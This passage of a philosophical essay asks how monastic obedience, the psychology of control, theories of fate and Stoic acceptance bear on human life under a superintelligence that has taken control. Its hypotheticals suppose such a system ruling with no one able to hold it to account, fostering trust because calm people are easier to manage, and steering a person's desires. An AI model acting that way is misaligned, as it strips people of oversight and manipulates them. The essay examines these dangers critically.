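Church law tries to stop superiors from abusing their authority. It requires members of religious orders to submit their wills to superiors, who stand in the place of God, but only "when they command according to the proper constitutions". A 2008 Vatican instruction, *The Service of Authority and Obedience*, allows members to refuse an order that plainly breaks God's laws or the order's constitutions, or that involves a serious and certain evil. These rules protect members less than they seem to, because abusers often spend months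 or years manipulating someone's conscience, and by the time the command comes, it may no longer look plainly wrong to that person.

De Lassus puts more faith in what he calls a community's "immune system", which includes its rule, its councils and visits from outside inspectors. He thinks new communities are at greater risk because a charismatic founder can be leader, lawmaker and judge all at once. That is plausible, but since his book first came out, many cases have come to light in old orders too. He also insists that obedience belongs to free people, writing in a line Devlin quotes that to be obedient "we must be capable of disobeying".

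Alfred Delp, a German Jesuit whom the Nazis hanged in February 1945, wrote in prison that his order's obedience had degenerated into "legal formalism". Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews, spoke of the "obedience of corpses" at his trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Nies, himself a Jesuit, recounts both statements and argues that Jesuits should take the living human being as their model instead of the dead body, and should insist on obedience only where there is consultation, oversight and a right of appeal.

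### Obeying a power nobody chose

Surrender seems to do people the most good when they have chosen it after a proper trial period, when some orders are off limits, and when they share a rule, work and friendships with others. They also need good reason to trust whoever they are obeying. These conditions come mostly from old rules and from what went wrong when people ignored them, since nobody has tested them experimentally.

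People living under a superintelligence would first lose the consent and trial year that come before a vow of obedience. If it had already taken control, it could explain its rules and ask everyone whether they agreed, but asking would mean little if it stayed in charge whatever they answered. People would also have no way to leave and return to their old lives.

The limits on an abbot's commands would be hard to reproduce under a superintelligence. It could publish a rule and keep it as faithfully as a good abbot does. But an abbot who breaks the Rule may have to answer to the bishop, and he expects to answer to God. Nobody on Earth could hold a superintelligence to its rule, so the rule would last only as long as the superintelligence chose to follow it.

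Monks have these protections because an abbot can be wrong or wicked. They don't ask for similar protection against God, because they believe God is perfectly good. A misaligned superintelligence could have an abbot's faults and something closer to God's power. Neither Benedict nor Ignatius recommends surrendering to a being that has both.

How much trust a superintelligence deserved would depend on what kind it was. A reliably good one would deserve trust, though people might need a long time to find out that it was good. A friendly one would deserve some trust, but people would be wise to keep their own opinions, even about something as ordinary as rain. If an indifferent or hostile one taught people to obey without question, they would be in the position of the Sodalicio's members, except that no higher authority could intervene as the pope did when he dissolved that group.

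People could still provide the rule, the work and the companions for themselves. Monks could go on singing psalms beside Ana's estuary under an indifferent superintelligence, provided it left them and the estuary alone. They would owe their obedience to God and their abbot, even though the superintelligence governed them. Similarly, Benedict's first monks lived in Italy under Gothic kings whom they hadn't chosen, couldn't remove and didn't make their vows to.

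## Do people who lose control turn to a controlling God, and does it help?

Monks give up control because they already believe in God. Some psychologists think that losing control also leads people to believe more strongly in a controlling God. If so, people whose lives depend on a superintelligence's decisions might come to trust it for a similar reason, whether or not it had earned their trust.

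Psychologists call this idea compensatory control theory. It holds that people want to see the world as orderly, and that feeling in control of their own lives is one of the main ways they do so. When something threatens that feeling, events start to look random, which makes people uncomfortable. They may first try to regain control themselves. If they can't, they can still believe that someone else is in charge, such as a God who intervenes in events or a strong government. Or they can find order in patterns, including imaginary ones, as in superstitions and conspiracy theories.

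This claim is narrower than the familiar one that religion is a comfort. It predicts that people who feel helpless will believe more in a God who controls events, but not necessarily in a God who made the universe and then left it alone.

### The first experiments

*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory. In the first experiment, participants described a pleasant event from the past few months. Half chose an event they had total control over, and half chose one they had no control over. The events were all pleasant so that a bad mood couldn't explain the results. Participants then rated how feasible it was that God, "or some type of nonhuman entity", is at least partly in control of events, and how far events follow such a being's plan.

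People who had recalled an event outside their control believed more strongly in a controlling God. Among participants who were asked about God as a creator instead, the kind of event they recalled made no difference to their answers. The theory predicts this pattern, but each group had only nine people.

Kay and colleagues also found that people who felt less in control defended their social and political system more. Across 67 countries, lower personal control was associated with more support for government control. In another experiment, they cast doubt on how useful outside systems of control are, and participants responded by overestimating their own control.

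If God and government do the same job, people should rely more on one when the other seems less dependable. Kay and other colleagues tested this with 48 Canadians, who read a made-up news article saying either that their government might fall soon or that it was secure. According to Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country*, those who read that an election could come at any time believed more in a controlling God. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) reports that, conversely, people whose faith in God is shaken turn to the government.

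Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, tested whether anxiety leads people who feel less in control to believe in a controlling God. They had 47 people imagine a scene likely to make them anxious. For half of them, the exercise also temporarily weakened their belief in their own control. The more anxious people in that half were, the more they afterwards believed in a controlling God, but anxiety had no such effect in the other half.

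The researchers randomly assigned who would lose control, but not who would become anxious. A blogger at Patheos (2009) noticed that much of the pattern came from people who had lost control, stayed calm and believed very little. Perhaps people with little belief in God stay calm when they imagine something scary. This wouldn't explain why the pattern appeared in only one half of the sample, but with about two dozen people in each half, that could have been chance.

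### Eight hundred people and a free dinner

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The team, which included Kay, settled its predictions and analyses before collecting any data. Participants did the same memory task and answered the same two questions about God.

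The effect did not appear. On a seven-point scale, Americans who had recalled an event outside their control scored 3.37 on average, against 3.20 for those who had recalled an event within their control. The Dutch averages were 2.55 and 2.76, a difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The American results were about eleven times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the Dutch results were about five times more likely.

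This is far better evidence than an experiment with nine people per group, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the task also failed to make people feel less in control of their lives. Those asked to describe an event outside their control did so, but the events weren't threatening, so they gave people no reason to turn to a controlling God. One American, for example, wrote about going out to dinner with a neighbour who paid the bill without anyone noticing.

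The weakness of the task is also a problem for the original result, because Kay's team used the same task in 2008. If it doesn't threaten people's sense of control, it is hard to see why it would have changed their belief in God. A pilot study at the time had suggested that the task worked, but Hoogeveen and colleagues cite seven later experiments, run by one of them with another researcher, that found no support for this or several similar methods. They also pooled the earlier tests of the effect on belief in God and found strong evidence for it overall, but most of those studies were small and gave weak evidence on their own, and their results varied a good deal.

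Participants also rated how much control they felt they had over their lives in general. Americans who felt less in control believed more in a controlling God, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of about -0.14. There was no relationship among the Dutch. Perhaps Americans who feel helpless turn to God because religion is all around them, whereas the Dutch can rely on a generous welfare state. But belief might also come first, since people who think God decides what happens to them have an obvious reason to report less control over their lives.

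Some people may respond to helplessness by wanting their own control back. *Control Deprivation Decreases, Not Increases, Belief in a Controlling God* (Alper and Sümer, 2019) describes an online experiment with 246 people. Among those who see themselves as highly independent of others, losing control reduced belief in a controlling God. Alper and Sümer suggest that such people are uncomfortable relying on an outside power to make up for what they have lost.

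The evidence on imaginary patterns is also mixed. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* describes surveys in which people who felt they lacked control believed more in conspiracy theories. But in experiments, lowering people's sense of control had only a small effect on belief in particular conspiracies and none on a general tendency to believe in them.

People who feel powerless are somewhat more likely to believe in a controlling God, at least in the United States. Nobody has shown convincingly that feeling powerless causes the belief.

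### Does the belief comfort people?

Belief in a controlling God could help people cope even if losing control never made anyone believe. For example, a man may believe in God because his parents did and still find comfort in that belief when his business fails.

The Covid-19 pandemic took control away from nearly everyone at once. For *Psychological wellbeing and belief in divine control during the third Covid-19 lockdown*, Village and Francis (2026) surveyed 3,430 members of the Episcopal Church, the American branch of Anglicanism, in the summer of 2021. They asked whether God had always been in control during the pandemic and could stop it at any point, whether it was a solely natural event, and whether science would save people without God's help. They also asked how participants' feelings had changed since before the pandemic.

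Participants who believed more strongly in God's control reported a slightly better change in feelings such as hope and happiness, and a slightly smaller increase in feelings such as stress and anxiety. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, personality, church tradition and how conservative people were. An earlier survey of 1,841 Anglicans in England, by the same researchers, also found some evidence that the belief helped.

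The effects are tiny. On its own, belief in God's control accounts for less than 2% of the differences in how people's good feelings changed, and about 0.25% of the differences for bad feelings. An emotionally volatile temperament mattered much more. The good feelings measured include trust and thankfulness, which churches teach people to have towards God, so some of the link between belief and good feelings may reflect what devout people think they ought to feel.

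Village and Francis acknowledge that they had no measurements from before the pandemic and relied on people's own sense of how they had changed. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A woman who got through the lockdowns well may find it easy to say that God was in control, while one whose husband died in intensive care may conclude that nobody was. If the widow left the church as a result, she probably never saw the survey. More than three-quarters of respondents were 60 or over.

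It is also unclear what participants meant by control. About 68% agreed that God had always been in control, but only 28% agreed that God could stop the pandemic at any point whatever people did. Half agreed that the pandemic was a solely natural event unrelated to God, so at least 18% must have agreed with both that statement and the one that God had always been in control. Perhaps they meant that God would somehow bring them through it. That would be closer to trusting a companion than to believing that God was managing the virus.

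Belief in a controlling God can also frighten people. Calvinists, who hold that God alone decides who is saved, have suffered from what In-Mind's *Death and deities* calls "salvation anxiety". Many former fundamentalists report still fearing divine punishment after they stopped believing in it. *Reflecting on God* describes two experiments on a brain signal linked to defensive reactions to mistakes. Reminders of religion weakened the signal in believers and strengthened it in nonbelievers. This brief change doesn't show lasting comfort, but it suggests that the same reminder can calm one person and unsettle another.

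A powerful controller is a comfort only to someone who expects to be treated well, as al-Ghazali's trusting child does.

### Do people who think about God trust machines more?

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. In one, half the participants first wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. People who were thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations about choices ranging from food to mutual funds. Data from 21 countries on people who use automated financial advisers were consistent with this result.

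Karataş and Cutright suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which mainly lowers their trust in human advisers. Cutright told Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that people still don't end up preferring AI, but their usual preference for human advice shrinks until the choice is closer to 50/50.

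Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the effect was no longer statistically different from zero, with effect sizes from 0.00 to 0.03 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), the original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, offer two possible explanations, which are whether participants had properly followed the instructions and how they already felt about AI. Either might matter, but an effect that disappears in five careful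 repetitions is a poor basis for predicting how anyone will respond to a superintelligence.

Religious people may still consult machines more than others do. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The main reason seems to be that they seek more moral advice in general, from people as well as chatbots. They also tended to see chatbots as having more moral authority, which explained a smaller part of the link. The second of the two surveys also measured respect for authority in general, which explained none of the link after controlling for the other factors. The surveys therefore offer little evidence that people who are used to obeying God simply transfer their obedience to a machine.

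People may nonetheless think of gods and machines in similar ways. In *God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020), 76 French psychology students rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on questions such as whether they could trust each one to protect and take care of them. Their attitudes to AI and robots resembled their attitudes to gods more than their attitudes to humans. But the resemblance was much stronger for anger and disappointment than for positive feelings like trust. Students who could see God as bad tended to see AI as bad too, but those who trusted God were only slightly more likely to trust AI.

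In a second study, 49 people decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Just before each string, the screen briefly showed a term for gods, for machines, for natural beings such as humans, or for something unrelated. After a term for gods or machines, people recognised religious words such as "sanctuary" about 59 milliseconds faster than neutral words. There was hardly any difference after the other terms. Spatola and Urbanska conclude that people associate gods with machines, but they also suggest that people may group the two together merely because neither is human. In either case, the result doesn't show that people trust both.

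### Would powerless people trust a superintelligence?

Some people who lost control to a superintelligence would probably turn to it, as others turn to a controlling God. The most relevant finding is that people with less control supported their government more, because a government, like a superintelligence, really does have power over people. But the experiments studied brief feelings of helplessness in people who then returned to their ordinary lives. No ethical experiment could take away people's control for good, so we can't be confident about what they would do if that happened.

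Even if compensatory control theory is true, it doesn't clearly predict that people would trust a superintelligence. The theory says that people who can't control events look for order somewhere else. A superintelligence that had taken over would be both the cause of their lost control and a possible source of order. If its decisions seemed erratic, they might turn to God instead, as the Canadians apparently did when they thought their government might fall. They might also invent conspiracy theories about what it was doing, and the more independent among them might want to fight it. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments, people who felt more powerful were *less* averse to medical AI, but if helplessness simply led to trust, they would have been more averse.

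A superintelligence that kept the power on and the shops stocked would be more likely to win people's trust. According to the theory, though, people who lose control need order, and a superintelligence could provide that without being good. An indifferent one that did everything on a fixed timetable might meet the need as well as a reliably good one, and so might a hostile one if it was predictable and hid its goals.

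Feeling comforted by a superintelligence would not show that it deserved trust. If people felt calmer because they believed it was looking after them, the belief would calm them equally well if it were false. A patient may feel better after seeing a confident quack. Likewise, the pandemic surveys are no evidence that God was in control, even if believing it did people good. Believers usually have other reasons for thinking that God is good. People living under a superintelligence would also need other reasons to trust it, and they would have to consider that it might have encouraged the belief because calm people are easier to manage.

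False comfort may do little harm to someone who can't change anything. A dying man who wrongly believes his estranged son has forgiven him loses little by it, and few people would want to correct him. But people under a superintelligence might still have choices, such as whether to store food, move away or help it with its plans, and misplaced trust could lead them to choose badly. Suppose Ana, who counts wading birds for a superintelligence that says it is saving her estuary, finds that she trusts it most in the weeks when she feels most helpless. She has learned something about why she trusts it, but her bird counts are better evidence of whether the estuary is safe.

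## Why strive if a higher will settles everything?

If a superintelligence has already settled how things will turn out, even people who still have choices may wonder why they should bother to choose well. People have asked the same question about fate and God for more than two thousand years.

### The lazy argument

In *de Fato*, a dialogue from 44 BC, Cicero sets out an ancient Greek argument against calling the doctor. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you see one. One or the other must be fated, so seeing a doctor is pointless. The Greeks called this the lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero notes that it works the same way without fate. If it has always been true that you will recover, then apparently you will recover with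 or without a doctor.

The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, so they had good reason to explain why people should still act. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, replied that there are two kinds of fated event. Some are "simple" and happen whatever anyone does, as when Socrates is fated to die on a certain day. Others are fated together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must also sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympics, he must also have an opponent. In the same way, your recovery from an illness may be fated together with your visit to the doctor.

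The lazy argument is wrong to claim that if you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. The fact that you will recover doesn't mean you would have recovered without one. Similarly, a woman who is going to win Sunday's marathon still has to run it.

The sceptic Carneades still objected that if earlier causes bind everything together, nothing is in our power. Chrysippus shows that seeing the doctor can make a difference, whereas Carneades doubts that it is up to you whether you see one. Chrysippus compared people to a cylinder, which needs a push to start moving but rolls because it is round. In the same way, he thought, events prompt people, but their own character determines how they respond. Carneades could have answered that the cylinder didn't choose to be round. But a sick man can decide whether to send for the doctor without settling this, because the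 medicine will work just as well whatever ultimately caused his decision.

Chrysippus's answer does not refute the lazy argument for simple events, which happen regardless of what anyone does. If Socrates will die today whatever he does, he has no reason to take precautions. So whether effort is pointless depends on how many events are simple.

### Robbers, doctors and camels

The same argument came back in sixteenth-century Geneva, with God in the place of fate. In *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, the Protestant reformer John Calvin taught that nothing happens except by God's providence, his ordering of events towards good ends. Calvin's critics asked why, if God has fixed the moment of your death, you should avoid a road full of robbers, call a doctor or move out of a house that is falling down.

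Calvin replied that God, who set the limits of our lives, also made us responsible for protecting our lives and gave us warnings and remedies to help. In his view, you may survive a danger because God has given you a way to avoid it. He added that God hides the future so that people will prepare for it as though it were in doubt.

This is Chrysippus's answer with two additions. The first is a God-given duty to look after oneself and others. A man who neglects a sick relative can't excuse himself by saying that God had already decided when the relative would die. Calvin says he should believe God willed the death and still blame himself. The second is confidence that God will bring good out of any plan, even though the believer doesn't know how it will go. Calvin lists the hazards of ordinary life at length, down to the tiles that might slide off a roof, to show how frightened people would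 be without this confidence.

Muslims tell a similar story about Muhammad. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 6605*, a report from one of the most respected collections of his sayings, he tells his companions that each of them already has a place assigned in paradise or in the fire. A man asks whether they should simply rely on that. "No, but carry on and do your deeds," Muhammad replies, because everyone will find it easy to do the deeds that lead to their place. The deeds are tied to the destination, much as seeing the doctor is tied to recovery for Chrysippus.

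In a better-known saying, a man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. The saying's authenticity is disputed. Amrayn's *Jami\` at-Tirmidhi*, an online edition of another collection, grades it "good", but the Arabic notes record that an early critic rejected it. Many Muslims accept the advice, whoever first gave it. Al-Ghazali's man with the scorpion sting plainly didn't accept it, since he held out the wrong hand to the healer.

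### Does fire heat the pot?

Calvin assumes that doctors really cure people and that ropes really hold camels. Some theologians thought this attributed too much power to doctors and ropes, and that God does everything directly.

Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who died in about 935, founded one of the main schools of Muslim theology. Thiele (2016), in *Conceptions of Self-Determination in Fourth/Tenth-Century Muslim Theology*, explains that al-Ash'ari had belonged to the rival Mu'tazilite school, which held that people create their own acts and could always have done otherwise, because God would be unjust to punish them if they didn't. Al-Ash'ari came to think this made God weak. He concluded that God creates every human act, including disobedience, and that nobody could act differently. "If the unbeliever were capable of believing," he wrote, "he would believe."

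Al-Ash'ari still had to explain why people are responsible for what they do. He pointed out that trembling with fever feels different from walking across a room. God creates both movements, but the trembling happens however hard a person tries to stop it. When someone walks, God creates the walking and, at the same moment, the person's power to walk. Al-Ash'ari said the person "acquires" the act, a word the Quran uses for deeds people must answer for.

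Thiele reads this as basing responsibility on doing what you want, and compares it to an example from the philosopher John Locke. A man stays in a room because he likes it there, and doesn't know that someone has locked the door. He stays by choice, even though he couldn't leave.

The power that a walker acquires doesn't produce the walking, so it is hard to see what it does. Al-Baqillani, a later member of the school, suggested that it relates to the act as knowledge relates to what is known. Knowing that it is raining really connects you to the rain, but doesn't make it rain. The comparison is ingenious but doesn't help much with the question of effort, because if my trying is connected to my success only in this way, it doesn't bring success about. An Ash'ari could still reach the same practical conclusion as Chrysippus, that people who want to succeed should try, because God gives success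 together with trying.

In *Summa Contra Gentiles*, a thirteenth-century defence of Christian belief, Thomas Aquinas rejects the idea that fire doesn't heat anything and God makes heat wherever there is fire. He argues that if created things did nothing, God would have made them for no purpose. We could also learn nothing about fire by watching what happens near it, which would make natural science impossible.

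But Aquinas also believes that God causes everything that happens, so he has to face the objection that when one agent is enough to do a job, a second is superfluous. God's power is enough to heat the pot, so either the fire or God would be superfluous.

His answer is that the heat comes wholly from God and wholly from the fire, in different ways, just as a whole letter comes from both the writer and her pen. They don't divide the work like two people carrying a table, where the more weight one takes, the less is left for the other. God gives the fire its existence and its power to heat, and keeps both going from moment to moment, so the fire does no part of the work without God. God could heat the pot without the fire, but out of generosity wants created things to be causes too.

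The comparison with a pen isn't perfect, since the woman didn't create the pen and could pick up another. Some readers will also find it mysterious how two causes could each produce the whole of the same effect. But if Aquinas is right, it can be true both that God cured a patient and that the doctor did.

### Did predestination make people idle?

People don't always draw the conclusions theologians recommend. Someone who believes God has settled everything might stop trying, even if Calvin's answer is good.

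Calvinists are the obvious test case for this question. Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) quotes their Westminster Confession of 1647, according to which God chose some people for eternal life before the world began, "without any foresight of faith or good works", and passed over the rest. No priest, sacrament or good deed could change the decision. Weber thought that this must have left believers with a terrible "inner loneliness", because nobody could help them with the matter they cared about most.

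Weber thought that belief in predestination usually made people more active, because they badly wanted to know whether God had chosen them. Pastors told them that restless work in their occupation was the best way to become confident that he had, according to a passage quoted in Mockingbird's *Anxious About Grace*. Weber concedes that the doctrine could lead to fatalism in people who dwelt on it emotionally.

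Working hard couldn't earn salvation, but it could serve as evidence of it. Similarly, a student who hopes she is gifted may study all night because bad marks would suggest she isn't, even though studying won't make her gifted. A superintelligence that had decided whom to keep might make people work just as anxiously. They would have better reason to work, though, since they might hope to influence its decision.

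Weber used this account to help explain why Protestant regions became richer. The economists Becker and Woessmann tested that explanation in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009) by comparing counties in late nineteenth-century Prussia. Because rich places might have been more inclined to turn Protestant, they used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Martin Luther started the Reformation. The new faith spread outwards from the town, so nearer counties were more likely to become Protestant for reasons that presumably had little to do with their wealth. Protestantism led to greater prosperity, but also to better schooling, because Protestants wanted people to read the Bible. The results are consistent with literacy explaining most of the economic difference, which would leave little for a special attitude to work to explain.

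Edwards (2016) reanalysed the same data with a method he considers more appropriate and concluded that the data are inconsistent with the literacy explanation. The economist Davide Cantoni studied the growth of 272 German cities between 1300 and 1900 and found that Protestantism had no effect on it.

We can't learn much about predestination from this. Most German Protestants were Lutherans, and Weber himself says that Luther let the doctrine fade into the background. A belief could also make people work harder without making their city grow. The history does show that people could hold the most extreme view of God's control and still lead strenuous lives, but not that the belief caused them to.

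### Reminders of God

Psychologists have tried to measure directly how thinking about God affects effort. In experiments published in 2012, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons reminded some participants of God and then measured how hard they tried. In one, engineering students made as many words as they could from a set of letters, believing that the task would predict their career success. Those reminded of God did worse, but only if they believed that outside forces could influence their careers.

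The researchers also found that thinking about God helped people resist temptation. Among participants who cared about eating healthily, those who had just read a passage about God ate fewer cookies. The researchers suggest that believers think of God as someone who both controls events and watches what people do. Believers may therefore relax about their careers, trusting God to take care of them, but still resist temptation because they believe God will notice if they give in.

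That is plausible, and would suggest that belief in a higher power changes what people work at more than how much they work. But the experiments used brief reminders of God, a method with a poor record. Laurin and other researchers also claimed that such reminders make people more willing to take risks that aren't immoral, because they expect God to protect them. *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records two attempts to repeat the work on risk. Both failed, including one made up of two preregistered experiments. These failures don't refute the findings about effort and cookies, which came from different experiments, but they are a good reason not to rely on those findings.

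Even a reliable result would be about people who thought about God for a few minutes, whereas Calvin's readers did so all their lives and had heard many sermons against idleness.

### A power that does the work itself

God, as these theologians understand him, could make human effort pointless, but only by a miracle. Calvin says that God sometimes works without means, or even against them. Even if God has decided that you will recover, that alone doesn't make the doctor useless, because God normally brings about the recovery through the doctor.

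A superintelligence doesn't keep doctors in existence or give them their power to heal, as God is said to. It is one more thing in the world, as they are, so if it cures you, they usually don't. Suppose it monitors everyone through a wristband and sends a drone with the right drug at the first sign of fever. You will now recover whether or not you call a doctor. The lazy argument was wrong about fate, but it is right in this case because the superintelligence has turned your recovery into what Chrysippus called a simple event.

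A superintelligence would not have this effect merely by knowing what will happen. Suppose it predicts that Ana, who counts birds for it beside her estuary, will mend the fence that keeps sheep off the nests. The fence still gets mended because she mends it. But suppose the superintelligence has also arranged for a robot to mend the fence on Friday if she hasn't done it by then. The fence will be sound by Saturday whatever she does. If she mends it on Thursday, it is still her work, but she can no longer tell herself that the nests depended on her.

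The superintelligence could also make sure the fence gets done by influencing what Ana wants. If it knows that she is proud, it might remark that her neighbour's fence looks better. Her effort would then be necessary, and on Thiele's reading of al-Ash'ari it would be her own act, because she wanted to do it. Carneades would say that the act wasn't in her power. Calvin believed that God directs people's wishes as he pleases, and found this reassuring because he was certain that God is good. Ana would want to know why the superintelligence cared about the fence before she felt reassured.

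How much human effort stayed useful would depend on the kind of superintelligence people had, and a kinder one might leave them less useful work to do. A reliably good or friendly machine would care whether people were ill, so it might well send drones to treat them. An indifferent one would leave doctors as busy as ever, at least until it wanted the hospital's land for something else. A hostile one could make effort pointless by ensuring that people failed whatever they did.

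Under an indifferent superintelligence, people would have much of Calvin's reason to work, but not his confidence that everything will turn out for the best. Atheists already live without that confidence, and most of them still take precautions such as locking their doors and going to the doctor.

Calvin's remark about the hidden future would also still apply, because people would rarely know which events the superintelligence had taken care of. Suppose its drones bring stray camels home on most nights. A camel owner would still have reason to tie up her camel, because she can't be sure that the drones will come tonight or that the superintelligence won't find another use for them next year, and tying a knot takes only a few seconds.

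## Can Stoic acceptance make a life without control a good one?

If drones cure every fever before anyone can send for a doctor, the doctor's skill stops making a difference to patients. A Stoic would agree but deny that this makes the doctor's life any worse. The Stoics thought people could live the best possible human life without controlling outcomes, as long as they controlled their own judgements and choices.

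Epictetus, who taught this bluntly, had lived under other people's power. He was once a slave in Rome, owned by a freedman of the emperor Nero, and he later left the city when the emperor Domitian expelled the philosophers. He was also lame. He wrote nothing himself, and his surviving teachings come from notes by his pupil Arrian.

### What is up to us

*The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* begins by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our opinions, desires, aversions and efforts, from what is not, such as our bodies, property, reputations and public offices. Epictetus says that people who think they control their health or money will keep getting upset and blaming gods and men. He also defines a master as anyone who can give or take away what you want or want to avoid. By that definition, a superintelligence would be master only of people who wanted or feared something that depended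 on it.

In the *Discourses*, Epictetus says that Zeus would have made his body and property free from interference if that had been possible. Instead, Zeus gave him "a small portion of us", meaning the ability to judge how things appear and to want them or not. When an imaginary tyrant threatens to chain him, Epictetus answers that the tyrant can chain his leg, but "my will not even Zeus himself can overpower".

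One of Epictetus's heroes is Agrippinus, whom the Senate tried under Nero. Agrippinus hoped the trial would turn out well and, since it was time for his exercise and cold bath, went off to have them. When he heard that the Senate had banished him but let him keep his property, he named a town on the road out of Rome: "Let us go to Aricia then, and dine."

This calm depends on the theory that virtue is the only good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics held that a virtuous person on the rack is exactly as happy as before the torture began. This is very hard to believe, even though by happiness they meant a life that goes well, which is closer to meaning than to pleasant feelings.

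The Stoics called health, wealth and reputation "preferred indifferents", things that a sensible person pursues but that don't make a life go better. A wise woman eats well and exercises, but if she falls ill anyway, she has lost nothing that her happiness depended on.

Ancient critics thought the Stoic view of health was incoherent. If health adds nothing to a good life, there is no reason to look after it, and if it adds something, virtue isn't the only good. One Stoic answer compares choosing well to dancing, where the dancer succeeds by dancing well and doesn't have to obtain anything. Another answer, from some modern scholars, is that people can't see what Zeus has planned, and looking after their health is usually their best guess at it. This fits a saying of Chrysippus, translated by Brennan in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* (2000), that if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would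 want to be ill, just as a foot with a mind would want to get muddy.

### If nothing prevents it

The Stoics advised people to pursue external things "with reservation". The Roman Stoic Seneca gives the example "I shall sail, if nothing occurs". Robertson (2013), in *Action with a "Reserve Clause" in Marcus Aurelius*, compares this to the Christian habit of writing "God willing" at the end of letters.

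Scholars disagree about how reservation works. On what Brennan calls the standard view, the condition is part of the wish. The Stoic wants to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise, and that wish always comes true. Brennan argues that the condition doesn't belong inside the wish. He is right to be suspicious of wishes that can't fail. If a runner wants to win unless she loses, she will get what she wants whether or not she trains, so it is hard to see why that wish would give her a reason to train.

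Seneca also offers a more modest idea, that failure hurts less if you never promised yourself success. The wise man plans to sail but knows that something might stop him, so a storm doesn't surprise him.

The best-known Stoic image of acceptance comes from *The Refutation of All Heresies*, a third-century Christian work by Hippolytus. A dog tied to a cart can follow willingly or be dragged, but it will go where the cart goes. Cleanthes, who led the Stoic school before Chrysippus, expressed the same thought in a prayer that Epictetus wanted people to keep ready at all times. Cleanthes asks Zeus and Destiny to lead him wherever they have decided and promises to follow cheerfully, adding that if he refused, he would be "wicked and wretched" and "must follow still."

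In the Stoic image of a dog tied to a cart, the dog has a good reason not to strain at the rope, but no reason to think the driver is going anywhere worthwhile. Cleanthes could follow cheerfully because he trusted Zeus.

The dog also makes Stoics look more docile than they were. Epictetus admired the senator Helvidius Priscus. The emperor Vespasian ordered Helvidius to stay away from the Senate, or at least to keep quiet there. Helvidius replied that as long as he was a senator, he had to attend and say what he thought right. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, he answered, "it is your part to kill; it is mine to die". Unlike a monk who has vowed obedience, a Stoic can accept whatever a ruler does to him and still refuse to obey.

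### A day that someone else arranged

Imagine that the superintelligence Ana works for has settled how everything will turn out for her one Tuesday, and that she knows nothing about it. The superintelligence will delete her morning bird count because it already has the numbers. Her sick neighbour will recover whether or not she brings him soup. In the evening, people who live by the estuary will meet to ask it not to drain the east marsh, and it will drain the marsh anyway.

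A Stoic would judge her Tuesday by how she acted and ignore all three results. He would ask whether she counted honestly when fog made it tempting to guess, brought the soup out of kindness, and told the truth at the meeting despite her fear of public speaking. If she did all this as a wise person would, her day went as well as a day can go. Saving the marsh would not have made the day any better for her, though she was right to prefer that outcome and to argue for it as hard as she could.

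Ana could fairly object that she spoke up for the sake of the marsh, and would rather have spoken badly and saved it. The Stoic can agree that the marsh was worth saving, but must hold that losing it did not make her life any less good. That seems wrong if succeeding at something beyond oneself is part of what makes a life meaningful. But it also seems wrong to say that her honesty and kindness were worth nothing that day because someone else had fixed the results. The Stoics were right that acting well is part of what makes a life good, but probably wrong that it is the only part.

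Suppose the superintelligence tells Ana that it will drain the marsh. Chrysippus, who would want even an illness if he knew it was fated, would apparently tell her to want the marsh drained. He could say this because he thought fate was the plan of a good and rational god, but Ana has no such reason to want what the superintelligence decides.

### Providence or atoms

Marcus Aurelius, Roman emperor from 161 to 180, often considered in his Stoic notes to himself whether the world has a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* counts nine passages where he sets out the alternatives of "providence or atoms". Either a good god arranges everything, as the Stoics believed, or atoms collide at random, as their rivals the Epicureans believed. Grumbling is wrong if there is providence, since things could not be better, and pointless if there are only atoms.

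Some scholars think Marcus Aurelius was unsure whether an intelligent nature governs the world or everything is confusion, or that he wanted an ethics that would hold either way. But he repeatedly concludes that an intelligent nature governs, and he often seems to raise the alternative to shame himself out of complaining. Still, in *Meditations* 12.14, he offers comfort for the worst case. If everything is confusion, he tells himself, he should be glad to have a ruling intelligence of his own in the storm. The storm may take his body, but "the intelligence at least it will not carry away."

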